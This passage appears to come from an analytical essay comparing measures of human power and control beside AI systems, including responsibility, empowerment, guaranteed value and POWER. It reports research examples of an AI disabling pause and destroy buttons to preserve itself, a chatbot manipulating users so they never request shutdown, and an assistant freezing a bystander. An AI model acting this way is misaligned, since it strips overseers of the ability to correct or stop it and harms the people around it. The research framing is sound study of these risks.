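The ranking follows from Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom. In welfare economics, the Pigou–Dalton principle holds that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one improves the distribution. Heitzig and Potham apply that principle to power among people but reverse it among a single person's goals. The second person's four capabilities are all ½, which gives her 0 bits of power. If we make one goal certain at the expense of another, her capabilities become 1, 0, ½ and ½, and her power rises to 0.58 bits. If we do the same with the other pair, she has two certain goals and 1 bit of power.

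This preference can lower a person's chance of reaching her goal. Suppose she is equally likely to have any of four goals. One AI policy makes two of them certain and the other two impossible, which gives her a 50% chance overall. Another policy gives her a 60% chance of whichever goal she pursues.

| | Two goals certain | All four goals at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Power, exponent 1 | 1 bit | 1.26 bits |
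| Power, exponent 2 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Average chance of getting what she wants | 50% | 60% |

With an exponent of 2, or any exponent above about 1.36, an AI would choose the policy under which she gets what she wants less often. A defender could reply that people plan ahead and adjust their goals to what they can count on. Someone who knows that two trains always run can arrange her life around them, which is harder with four trains that each run on 60% of days. That is a good reason to value reliability, but it applies only if she can change her goal, and the 50% and 60% in the table are calculated for a fixed goal.

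Some of the noise comes from the person herself. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, she tells a robot to do A or B but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. With a discount of 1% per step, her capability for either goal is 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately. Her capability rises to 0.96 if the robot asks her to confirm once and starts again when the answers conflict. Asking a second time would catch a few more mistakes, but the extra delay would bring her capability slightly below 0.96. Asking once is therefore the best policy for any exponent. A robot that maximised her empowerment would have no reason to ask, because her mistakes are not included in the empowerment measure.

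### Ten marksmen and one live bullet

In the previous examples, the noise was in the world or in the person's actions. Chockler and Halpern also consider an agent who lacks information. Ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which is which.

The death depends on the marksman with the live bullets, so his degree of responsibility is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility over the situations they consider possible before acting. Each marksman thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

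Chockler (2016) points out in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the probability in this definition represents what an agent knows, not chance in the world. The live bullets are already in one particular rifle. If a marksman checks his rifle and finds blanks, his blame falls to 0. If he tells the others, their blame rises to 1/9, but everyone's responsibility stays the same throughout.

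Blame can also depend on what an agent should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills him. The doctor may have a degree of responsibility of 1, but perhaps no blame if he had no idea of the side effect. They add that what he should have known may matter more in law than what he actually knew. People also disagree about whether luck, such as being handed the live rifle, should affect responsibility.

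For the marksmen, blame and average effect are both 1/10. If the other nine fire, the prisoner is certain to die when the tenth man fires too and has a 90% chance of dying when he does not. Empowerment again depends on whether hidden facts count as part of the state. If they do, the man with the live rifle has 1 bit of empowerment over whether the prisoner dies and the others have none, which averages 0.1 bits per man. If the loading is instead treated as unknown, each man has about 0.055 bits.

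Blame and average effect differ when an act could either cause or prevent an outcome. In the box with two separate coins, opening the left shutter has a 1/4 chance of showing heads where the right one would have shown tails, and a 1/4 chance of the reverse. These possibilities cancel in the average effect, which is zero, but her degree of blame for heads is 1/4 because responsibility is never negative.

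That difference could matter a lot in medicine. Suppose a drug kills 10% of patients, all of whom would otherwise have lived, and saves another 10% who would otherwise have died. The death rate stays the same, so a regulator who looked only at the average effect would conclude that the drug does nothing. A doctor who knows these figures but can't tell which patients the drug will kill has a degree of blame of 1/10 for a death each time she prescribes it. A trial would show the same death rate for the drug as for a sugar pill, so finding the harm would take some knowledge of how the drug works.

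### Does Turner's POWER count luck?

In 2021, Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER for studying whether AI systems tend to seek power. POWER is the value an agent could obtain by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions, which are rules that assign a value to each result. Oberman objects that this confuses control with luck, because an agent that receives a large reward whatever it does has high POWER but no ability to steer anything. Empowerment avoids this problem because it ignores the value of results.

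The sixteen-number screen shows how much the objection depends on the reward functions. If each number's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of the sixteen averages 16/17, so the dial has a POWER of about 0.94. The useless lever and the stuck screen both have a POWER of 0.5, the average value of a result that nobody chose. In this case, luck adds nothing beyond the baseline of 0.5 that every device shares.

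Empowerment gives the same score to a choice between two certain results and a choice between two coin tosses, but POWER scores the first 0.67 and the second 0.62. Each toss averages a better result with a worse one, which leaves less to gain from choosing well.

Oberman's objection applies once the reward functions favour some results over others. A machine that pays out whatever the person does offers no choice, but if every reward function values its payment at 0.95, its POWER is 0.95, slightly more than the dial's. A defender of POWER could insist on reward functions that favour no result, but then an evacuation would count for no more than a change of wall colour. Critics of the theorems about power-seeking have attacked the choice of reward functions for other reasons. Oberman avoids that choice by using guaranteed values instead.

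A better reply is to subtract the value that the person would get by acting at random. The payout machine then scores 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 and the dial scores 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. This removes the effect of luck but still gives more weight to important results. However, it again requires a default, and acting at random is a strange default for someone such as a bus driver.

Oberman's framework limits how far randomness can distort the rankings. If an agent in one position can bring about everything it could in another, then POWER, empowerment and every other measure that never falls as options are added will rank the first position at least as high. For example, someone who turns the dial at random can reproduce the results of the useless lever, so none of these measures can rank the lever above the dial. But someone with the dial can't reproduce the results of the payout machine, or vice versa,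 so measures can disagree about which of those two ranks higher.

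## What if the AI can react, or withdraw its cooperation?

Unlike a coin or a faulty button, an AI may react to what a person does, and it may later change the rule it follows. The staircase lamp shows how much this matters. The person sets one switch to 0 or 1, an AI sets the other, and the lamp is on exactly when the two settings differ. This wiring is the same in all the examples below.

If the AI's switch stays where it is, moving hers always changes the lamp's state, so her degree of responsibility for that state is 1 every evening. The AI's degree of responsibility is 1 too, because the rule treats both switches alike. The other measures also depend on the AI's policy and on what each side can see.

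### Four policies for one lamp

Suppose the AI sets its switch by tossing a fair coin and hides the result until the person has chosen. If she chooses 0, the lamp comes on when the coin gives 1. If she chooses 1, it comes on when the coin gives 0. The chance is one half either way, so the lamp carries no information about her choice:

I(her setting; lamp) = H(lamp) − H(lamp | her setting) = 1 − 1 = 0

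No mixture of the two settings does better, so her empowerment over the lamp is 0 bits.

If she instead sees the coin before she chooses, she can match the AI's setting to keep the lamp dark or differ from it to light the lamp. Whatever the coin shows, her two choices lead with certainty to different results, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. The AI behaves as before, and only her information has changed. The average effect depends on which acts are compared. Changing from "match" to "differ" has an average effect of 1, but moving her switch from 0 to 1 still has an average effect of zero, because it lights the lamp on half the evenings and darkens it on the other half.

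A different AI, the copier, waits until she has chosen and then sets its switch to the same value. The lamp is dark whether she chooses 0 or 1. With only one possible result, her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The copier has 1 bit, because it could light the lamp by choosing the other value. It is in the position she was in when she could see the coin.

Finally, an idle AI always leaves its switch at 0. The lamp then follows her switch, and she has 1 bit of empowerment. But suppose the idle AI can see her switch and could move its own at any time. Then the AI also has 1 bit of empowerment, and she keeps hers only as long as the AI leaves its switch at 0.

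| AI's policy | Her degree of responsibility | Lamp changes if she acts otherwise and the AI follows its policy | Average effect of moving her switch to 1 | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden coin | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Visible coin | 1 | yes | +1 or −1, depending on the coin | 1 bit |
| Copier | 1 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 bit |

In these figures, the outcome variable is the lamp alone. If it also included the position of her own switch, she would have 1 bit in every row, for the same reason that the toggle board scored highly.

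Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build the AI's present policy into the calculation by averaging over what the AI does:

P(next state | her act) = Σ P(AI's act) × P(next state | her act, AI's act)

For the hidden coin, this gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ for either of her settings. In their model, the person and the robot act at the same time, so a copier would need one more step to respond.

### Is she responsible for a lamp she cannot light?

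The copier's row looks contradictory. Suppose the person chooses 1, the copier chooses 1 and the lamp stays dark. If she had chosen 0, the copier would have too, and the lamp would still have stayed dark. By the plain dependence test, her act made no difference, yet her degree of responsibility for the darkness is 1.

The score follows from Chockler and Halpern's definition of a cause, which requires that the act and the outcome both occurred, as they did here. It then lets us hold other variables at chosen values and test whether the outcome depends on the act. If we hold the copier's switch at its actual value of 1 and move hers to 0, the settings differ and the lamp is on. The definition also requires the lamp to go dark again when we return her switch to 1 and leave the copier's at 1. It does, so her act is a cause. The number *k* counts only the other variables that we have to move from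 their actual values. The copier's switch stayed at its actual value, so *k* is 0 and her responsibility is 1/(0 + 1) = 1.

The same reasoning applies to Suzy, whose rock broke the bottle before Billy's could. Her responsibility is 1/2 if one has to imagine that Billy never threw. But in the model that includes which rock hit, one can keep Billy's throw and hold fixed the fact that his rock missed. This changes no variable, so Suzy's responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern regard it as somewhat unreasonable to imagine Billy missing when Suzy does not throw, because his aim is perfect. They describe a refinement in which the modeller lists the allowable settings. If the list excludes that case, Suzy's responsibility returns to 1/2.

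The refinement makes a larger difference for the copier. If a setting is allowable only when the two switches agree, we can't hold the copier's switch at 1 while moving the person's to 0. No other allowable setting makes the lamp depend on her either, so her act is not a cause. Her responsibility then falls from 1 to 0, which matches her empowerment.

Someone who wants to know who is to blame for the lamp being off last night might still prefer the original definition. If the copier were a human neighbour, few people would treat their choice as part of the wiring. But a score of 1 is a misleading measure of what the person can do, since she could try every evening for a year and never light the lamp.

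### Holding the AI's policy fixed

Empowerment, average effect and plain dependence all let the AI respond as its policy directs. Researchers who study whether people can switch AI systems off often make the same choice. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call an AI obedient if it is certain to shut down when somebody sets the human's request to "shut down":

P(shutdown | do(request = shut down)) = 1

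The intervention matters because an AI could avoid ever receiving the request. The running example is a chatbot rewarded for keeping people in conversation. If it always talked the user out of asking it to stop, nobody would see it disobey. To find out whether it would obey, we have to set the request directly and leave the chatbot's policy unchanged.

Carey and Everitt also describe a chatbot that first manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she requests. This works like the staircase lamp with the AI's switch stuck at 1. Her request gives her 1 bit of empowerment over whether the chatbot shuts down, and the result depends on her request every time, but the chatbot fails the test of obedience. In their example, it still shuts down when it should, because it works out what the user values.

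Even an obedient AI can keep people from using the off switch by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions to obedience: shutting the AI down must not leave the human below a neutral level of wellbeing, and the human must ask for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. They prove that when all three conditions hold, the human gets at least the neutral level on average. The proof applies to a particular AI policy and a particular human, so the conditions have to be checked again for a new policy.

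### The best result she can guarantee

Guaranteed value removes the assumption that the AI will keep its policy. It is the best result a person can secure whatever the AI does:

Guaranteed value = max over her policies of [min over the AI's policies of the value she gets]

Suppose she wants the lamp on, so a lit lamp counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. The AI has been idle for months but can move last. If she chooses 0, the AI can leave its switch at 0, and the lamp is dark. If she chooses 1, the AI can move its switch to 1, and the lamp is again dark. The worst result of either choice is 0, so her guaranteed value, which is the better of the two worst results, is also 0, even though the lamp has followed her switch every evening. Tossing a coin does not help her, because the AI sees her switch's final position before it moves.

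The order of moves matters more than the number of settings the AI has. If the AI must choose first and show its setting, she can always choose a different one, so her guaranteed value is 1. If neither side sees the other's choice, suppose she chooses 1 with probability *p*. The lamp comes on with probability *p* if the AI chooses 0 and 1 − *p* if it chooses 1. The smaller of these probabilities is largest at *p* = ½, so she can guarantee an even chance of turning the lamp on by flipping a coin. This isn't evidence of control, because the result depends on the coin and she could guarantee the same chance of keeping the lamp off.

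The copier and the idle AI show what separates the measures:

| What one holds fixed about the AI | Measure | Copier | Idle AI that can move last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its act on this occasion | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Its present policy | Empowerment | 0 | 1 bit |
| Nothing beyond the moves open to it | Guaranteed value | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle row distinguishes an AI that thwarts her every evening from one that never has. Guaranteed value gives both the same score, which is useful for measuring what the person would have left if the AI behaved differently, but not for measuring how it does behave.

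### The kindly master

Political philosophers have long argued about this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a standard example, in which a master has the legal right to treat his slaves as he pleases but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes, these slaves are largely free, and freer than the slaves of a cruel master, which many people find absurd.

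The philosopher Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition of political thought conclude that freedom is non-domination. A person is free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome, where having a master, or *dominus*, made someone unfree whether or not the master used his power.

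In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a slave learns to read his master's moods and so avoids punishment more and more often. He is better off, but republicans deny that he is freer. Similarly, in the lamp example, suppose the AI's settings look random at first, but the person learns to predict them nine times in ten. Her empowerment rises from 0 to 1 − h(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits, but her guaranteed value stays at 0 if the AI can still move last.

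Oberman builds Pettit's idea into the definition of human power. The human chooses a policy, the adviser chooses its messages to make the result as bad as possible, and the human's power is the set of values she can guarantee for every goal she might have. Oberman takes the minimum over messages so that the definition measures her position whatever the adviser might want. However, Oberman uses a counterfactual measure for the adviser's power.

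In the smallest version of this model, where reliance grows as the adviser cultivates it, a person who follows the advice 95% of the time can guarantee only 5% of the value she could get alone. She still gets all of that value if the adviser always recommends what she would have done anyway. Oberman records the other 95% as a credit for benevolence, which brings her overall loss to zero, but writes that "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". Keeping both figures helps distinguish cases where the guarantee is the same. In the lamp example, when the person wants light, her guarantee is 0 with either AI, but the credit is 1 for the idle AI and 0 for the copier.

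In Oberman's model, the human chooses her own plan without using what the messages reveal. This matters because in the visible coin example, seeing the AI's setting raised her guarantee from ½ to 1. Oberman proves that a person who can use the messages has at least as strong a guarantee as one who cannot, but leaves open whether the guarantee falls steadily as reliance grows.

Critics reply that non-domination is just a complicated name for being reliably left alone, which a master who is certain to remain kind also offers. Pettit answers that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely, and that improving the master's character still leaves him with power over his subjects. Republicans want to reduce that power or his subjects' dependence on him.

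### Does the worst case make everyone powerless?

If the measure takes the minimum over everything the other party could physically do, hardly anyone can guarantee anything. A surgeon could kill the patient, and a neighbour could cut the cable to the lamp. A sufficiently capable AI could undo almost any human act, so a person's guaranteed value beside it would be close to zero however well the AI behaved. The measure would then give everyone nearly the same score, so it couldn't help anyone choose between two AI systems. Some dependence also seems worth having. The encyclopedia discusses the objection that children depend on their parents' power, yet few people would want to free them from it.

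One reply is to take the minimum over fewer actions. Oberman's adviser can only send messages, which take effect only when the person follows them. Republican theorists also limit the worst case, because they object only to arbitrary power. On one account in the encyclopedia, power is not arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it. On another, power is not arbitrary if the people affected control it. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse to give her the key tonight, but he would be following her instructions.

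In the lamp example, the person could tell the AI at noon to cancel anything she does with the switch after midnight. After midnight the AI is a copier, and her empowerment is zero. But she chose its policy and can change it the next day, so a measure that starts at midnight doesn't count the control she exercised at noon.

An AI can limit the worst case by making binding commitments. Heitzig and Potham include these in the 2025 version of their theory, where the human considers the worst action that the AI's earlier commitments still permit. In their example, an AI can do task A or task B but does not know which one a person wants. She has two buttons. The AI can do one task immediately, wait for her to press a button without saying how it will respond, or first commit to what each button will do.

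If it makes no commitment, the worst permitted response to either button is the task she does not want. Both buttons look equally bad, so the AI's model of her presses one at random. With an exponent of 2 and no discounting, the choices compare as follows if she presses the right labelled button nine times in ten:

| What the AI does | Chance of A if she wants A | Chance of B if she wants B | Goal-attainment power |
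|---|---|---|---|
| Does task A immediately | 1 | 0 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| Plans a response to each button but keeps it secret | 0.5 | 0.5 | log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit |
| Commits to what each button does | 0.9 | 0.9 | log₂ 1.62 ≈ 0.70 bits |

An AI that maximises her power therefore makes the commitment, provided she would press the right button more than about 71% of the time.

However, Heitzig and Potham use the minimum only to model how she chooses. They then calculate her chance of success from what the AI will actually do, so their power measure is not a guaranteed value. They say they include the minimum to give the AI a reason to make commitments, not because people really think so cautiously. In this example, averaging over the permitted actions would give the same result, since both buttons would still look alike.

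Their 2026 paper replaces the minimum with the person's beliefs, which must give some probability to every action the AI has not ruled out. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational and does not care about commitments as such, an AI that fully maximises long-term power can do no better than to commit at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway. But a commitment increases her power only by helping her make better-informed choices. If she already expects the idle AI to stay idle, a commitment would not change what she does. Her guaranteed value would rise from 0 to 1, but her power and her empowerment would both stay at 1 bit, so an AI that maximised either of them would have no reason to commit.

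The AI can give her a guarantee without giving up the lamp. It could commit to leaving its switch at 0, or to choosing first and showing her its setting, as with the visible coin. Either commitment raises her guaranteed value to 1. Committing to stop looking at her switch would raise it only to ½.

All this assumes that the commitment binds. If the AI can break its promise, both settings remain open to it and her guaranteed value is still 0. Disconnecting the AI from its switch after it has chosen would be more convincing. A limit on an AI's influence over society faces a further difficulty because, as Oberman notes, the people who enforce it may themselves rely on the AI. Even a binding commitment is not enough by itself. If a copier publicly commits to cancelling every move, it has no discretion left, but the person still cannot light the lamp. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of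 a community whose known, non-arbitrary rules regulate every detail of life, so that its members escape arbitrary power but have hardly any choices.

### Help that the AI could withdraw

An AI could reduce a person's power without turning hostile, simply by no longer helping her. Suppose she can attain any of sixteen goals with its help and any of four without it. Under the AI's present policy, she has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of power. If the AI might withdraw but could not obstruct her, she could count on only log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it might also obstruct her, she could perhaps count on none. A worst-case measure that allows for obstruction therefore underestimates her power when the AI can only withdraw.

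Counting an AI's help as part of a person's power can give the AI a reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper analyses an AI that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most values of the model's parameters, the AI disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables it if it expects people to press the buttons too often or if its help adds too much to their power. So the AI has a stronger reason to stop people from pausing it when they depend on it more.

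Heitzig and Potham suggest a correction between trusting the present policy and assuming the worst. The AI would plan as if, at each step, it had a small chance of starting to act at random or minimise human power. If that chance were 1% per step, it would have only a 37% chance of remaining helpful for 100 steps, so an AI that looked that far ahead would have a reason to prepare people to manage without it. Someone would have to choose the probability, and a very small one would have almost the same effect as trusting the present policy.

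### Both parties can score high

When the AI is idle, the person and the AI each have 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp, although the lamp has only two states. Each also has a degree of responsibility of 1. As with the film recommendations, the two capacities are not shares of one total. Hers is calculated on the assumption that the AI's switch stays at 0, and the AI's on the assumption that she will not respond to what it does.

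Guaranteed values for opposite results do behave like shares. If she has a policy that guarantees a lit lamp with probability *v*, and the AI has one that guarantees a dark lamp with probability *w*, both could follow their policies on the same evening. The lamp cannot be both lit and dark, so *v* + *w* cannot exceed 1. When the idle AI can move last, *w* is 1 and *v* is 0.

Human and AI power can also grow together. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that does research and tells people what it finds. People gain options from the findings they understand, and the AI gains those options too, plus others from findings that only it understands. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is a problem if human power really rises. A worst-case measure gives some reason for concern, because the same research could give the AI new ways to obstruct people. A person's empowerment may therefore rise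 while the value she can guarantee falls.

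## How often do the measures disagree?

Examples chosen to show a disagreement don't tell us how common it is. For the smallest shared decisions, we can list every possible case. Suppose a person and an AI each supply one bit, and a rule uses the two bits to decide whether to send a message. The person's bit records whether she approves, and the AI's bit is a fair coin toss that she cannot see. The two bits have four combinations, and for each one a rule either sends the message or holds it back, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules.

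### All sixteen rules

| What the message depends on | Number of rules | Chance that her act makes the difference | Size of the average effect | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her bit alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| One combination has a different result from the other three | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.32 bits |
| Whether the two bits match | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI's bit alone, or nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

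Double approval belongs in the second row. The message goes out only if both approve, so her act matters on the half of occasions when the AI approves. If she withholds approval, the message never goes out, and if she approves, it goes out half the time. Her acts carry the most information when she approves two times in five:

h(1/5) − 2/5 × 1 ≈ 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits

The two matching rules work like the staircase lamp with a hidden coin. Changing her act would always change the outcome, but she can't tell which outcome her act will produce.

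The two measures rank the second and third rows in opposite order. Someone who wanted to give her more say would choose a matching rule if they went by her chance of making a difference, but double approval if they went by empowerment. Of the 120 pairs that the sixteen rules form, the measures rank 92 the same way (counting shared ties) and 16 in opposite order. The other 12 pairs are tied on one measure but not on the other.

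Average effect ranks the rules exactly as empowerment does, so the disagreement here is between single-case dependence and the other two measures, rather than between counterfactual and information measures. This disagreement disappears if she can see the AI's bit before she acts, as it did for someone who could see the coins in the box.

The same split appears in research on elections. Diskin and Koppel (2010), in *Voting power*, distinguish a voter's "control", the uncertainty about the result that remains once everyone else has voted, from "informativeness", the uncertainty that this vote alone removes. If every vote is a fair coin toss, control equals the chance that the vote changes the result. Under double approval, her informativeness is 0.31 bits, slightly below her empowerment because she approves half the time instead of two times in five.

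### Responsibility and empowerment on the same cases

No published study appears to compute both degree of responsibility and empowerment for the same cases. Oberman compares empowerment with other measures of power, but only in theory and without including degree of responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility among agents using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It takes the agents' capabilities into account, but apparently not through empowerment. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports an experiment that measured how much people contributed to decisions they made with an automated aid. Their measured responsibility fell as the aid became more accurate, and less accurate participants took on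 more responsibility than was optimal. The paper does not compare measured responsibility with empowerment.

The sixteen rules are small enough to fill some of the gap by hand. Suppose she approves half the time. Under double approval, her degree of responsibility for the result is 1 if the AI approves. If both withhold approval, it is 1/2, because the result would depend on her after one change, the AI's approval. If she approves and the AI does not, it is 0. The average over the four combinations is

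(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 0) / 4 = 5/8

Degree of responsibility is always 1 under a matching rule, so it ranks the matching rules above double approval. The chance of making a difference gives the same order, and empowerment gives the reverse. Under double approval, the partial credit given when both withhold approval narrows the gap but does not close it.

### Rules with more inputs

The closest published comparison is in *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (Heckel, Schober and Bossert, 2011), which studies networks of on/off elements that model how genes regulate one another. For each input to a rule, the paper compares the chance that flipping the input changes the output with the mutual information between the two. An input that carries a lot of information about the output must also have a good chance of changing it, but an input can have a good chance of changing the output without carrying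 much information about it, as the matching rules show.

Heckel and colleagues found a closer link between the measures for "unate" rules, where each input can push the output in only one direction. Approvals, vetoes and majority votes are unate. A matching rule is not, because an approval can either send the message or stop it, depending on the other input. When the inputs to a unate rule are fair coin flips, both measures rank them in the same order.

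The share of rules with this guarantee shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. The third column below uses counts from *Number of bipolar Boolean functions*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences ("bipolar" means unate). The last column counts the rules under which the person's act sometimes makes a difference but her empowerment is exactly zero, assuming every AI bit is a hidden fair coin.

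| Hidden AI bits | Possible rules | Unate rules | Act sometimes matters, empowerment zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 (88%) | 2 (13%) |
| 2 | 256 | 104 (41%) | 54 (21%) |
| 3 | 65,536 | 2,170 (3%) | 12,614 (19%) |
| 4 | about 4.3 billion | 230,540 (0.005%) | about 601 million (14%) |

The last column falls after two AI bits only because her empowerment is less often exactly zero. With ten hidden AI bits and a rule picked at random, her act changes the outcome about half the time, but her empowerment averages less than a thousandth of a bit because her approval sends the message about as often as it stops it.

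Rules picked at random are a poor model of real mechanisms, though. Heckel and colleagues found that every rule was unate in a published model of the genes that control metabolism in the bacterium *E. coli*. The model has 798 elements and 1,160 connections. They think unate rules are typical of biology, where a regulator usually either activates a gene or represses it, but not both. Many arrangements between people and AI systems are probably unate too, since a person's approval rarely makes an action less likely. The exceptions would be systems that work against the person, or that combine her input with something she can't see.

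In the *E. coli* model, the number of connections an element has is also a poor guide to how much information it carries about the others. Oxygen has 73 outgoing connections and glucose has 99, but oxygen carries 37 bits of information about the other elements, summed one element at a time, and glucose carries 19.3.

Measures of causation mostly agreed in a wider comparison. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, applied about a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and information theory to a system with eight states. They varied how reliably each state led to the next and how often different states led to the same one. Nearly all the measures rose with reliability and fell as more states led to the same one. This held whether they weighted possible causes equally, by how often they occurred or by closeness to the actual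 state.

That agreement is less surprising given that, as Comolatti and Hoel show, most of the measures combine the same two probabilities: that of the effect given the cause, and that of the effect without it. Even the measures they take from Lewis and other philosophers of causation compare probabilities, as average effect does. The exception to the agreement was a measure of how far the next state moves when one bit of the present state flips, which is the closest on their list to the chance of making a difference. They suspect that this exception resulted from how they had labelled the states.

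### Fifty thousand random states

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran a simulation to see how often empowerment and goal-based measures agree in situations that nobody designed to separate them. In each state, a person has eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome is a possible goal, and she always picks the action most likely to achieve her goal. They generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each and ranked the states within each environment.

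The comparison covered empowerment, goal revelation and B, the minimum goal revelation that a person's goal-attainment power guarantees. B rises whenever that power does, so ranking states by either one gives the same order.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Pairs of states in the same order | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and power | 0.62 | 81% | 41.8% |
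| Empowerment and power | 0.58 | 79% | not reported |

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is the share of pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order, so the third column can be calculated from the second. Two unrelated measures would rank the same state first out of 50 only 2% of the time.

Many of the disagreements about the best state are small. The state with the most power was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. An AI that used one measure instead of another would therefore usually have chosen a good state, though often not the best.

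The correlations depend on the size of the problem. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions but 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments are far larger, but the simulation doesn't justify extrapolating to them.

The design also favours agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Every outcome is a goal, so nothing resembles the toggle board, and the wires between goals and results are not crossed. Adding a toggle board or crossed wires could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The simulation also did not include degree of responsibility or any other measure that compares her act with an alternative, so the 57.8% does not estimate how often empowerment agrees with the counterfactual family.

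### A bystander on a grid

The two families can also be combined. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues measure a person's effective empowerment and then ask how it would have differed with another AI assistant. They are concerned with bystanders, people who share a space with somebody else's assistant. An assistant disempowers a bystander if

Bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant > 0

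Each side is a sum over a whole episode, in which later steps count for less. The reference assistant acts at random.

Their test world is a grid of 5 × 5 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, which moves elsewhere once they reach it. The assistant can shift boxes, and its training rewards only what helps the user. One version maximises the user's effective empowerment, and the other infers the user's goal and helps with that. Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities and recorded how often the assistant disempowered the bystander:

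| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates therefore range from 27% to 96%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues quote 27–56%, which covers only the assistants that maximised empowerment. The assistant's objective made a significant difference only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. Greater ability did not always make things worse for the bystander. For assistants that maximised empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% once they could move any box.

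Freezing had the most striking effect. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was near, perhaps because the bystander's movements made it harder to help the user reach their goal. The other assistant's calculation already treated the bystander's moves as random, which may have removed the reason to interfere. Other assistants did less obvious harm. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode.

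The results also depend on the layout. In a separate test with 110 layouts, where an agent had to fetch a key before entering its goal, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Training the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not significantly change it in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

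The definition includes any fall in empowerment, however small. If the experiments applied no threshold, an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%. The five rates between 43% and 61% would then be weak evidence of a tendency to disempower, unlike the 96% rate.

The result also depends on the default that the trained assistant is compared with. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box. An assistant that acts at random would sometimes move it, so the trained one counts as disempowering by comparison. If the default were no assistant, the loss would be zero, because the bystander would be equally stuck in both cases.

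Yang and colleagues chose empowerment because a state can remain reachable even when the bystander's actions no longer determine whether it occurs. Suppose a lift normally takes the bystander to whichever of two floors they select, until an assistant reprograms it to follow the user's schedule. It now goes to each floor half the time, whatever the bystander presses. The bystander's empowerment and average effect both fall to 0. But both floors are still reachable, so a reachable-state count stays at 1 bit, and a side-effect measure that checks only which states are reachable would not detect the change.

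The program that estimates empowerment in these experiments could also miss some of this. It tries each of the bystander's possible first moves equally often and looks three steps ahead while everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random. It therefore detects boxes that the trained assistant has left in the way, but not how that assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. It could miss an assistant that waited for each move and then cancelled it, like the copier at the staircase lamp.

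### What do people choose?

Two experiments tested whether people distinguish control from mere variety. In Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines turn a star into another star. On one machine, larger slots produced larger stars. A second produced the same size whichever slot one used, and a third produced a random size. With three slots, the measures score them as follows:

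| Machine | Reachable-state count | Empowerment over the star's size |
|---|---|---|
| Size follows the slot | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Always the same size | 0 | 0 |
| Random size | 1.58 bits | 0 |

Yiu and colleagues call the second machine "controllable" because its result is predictable, but a user cannot change the size, so the machine's empowerment is zero.

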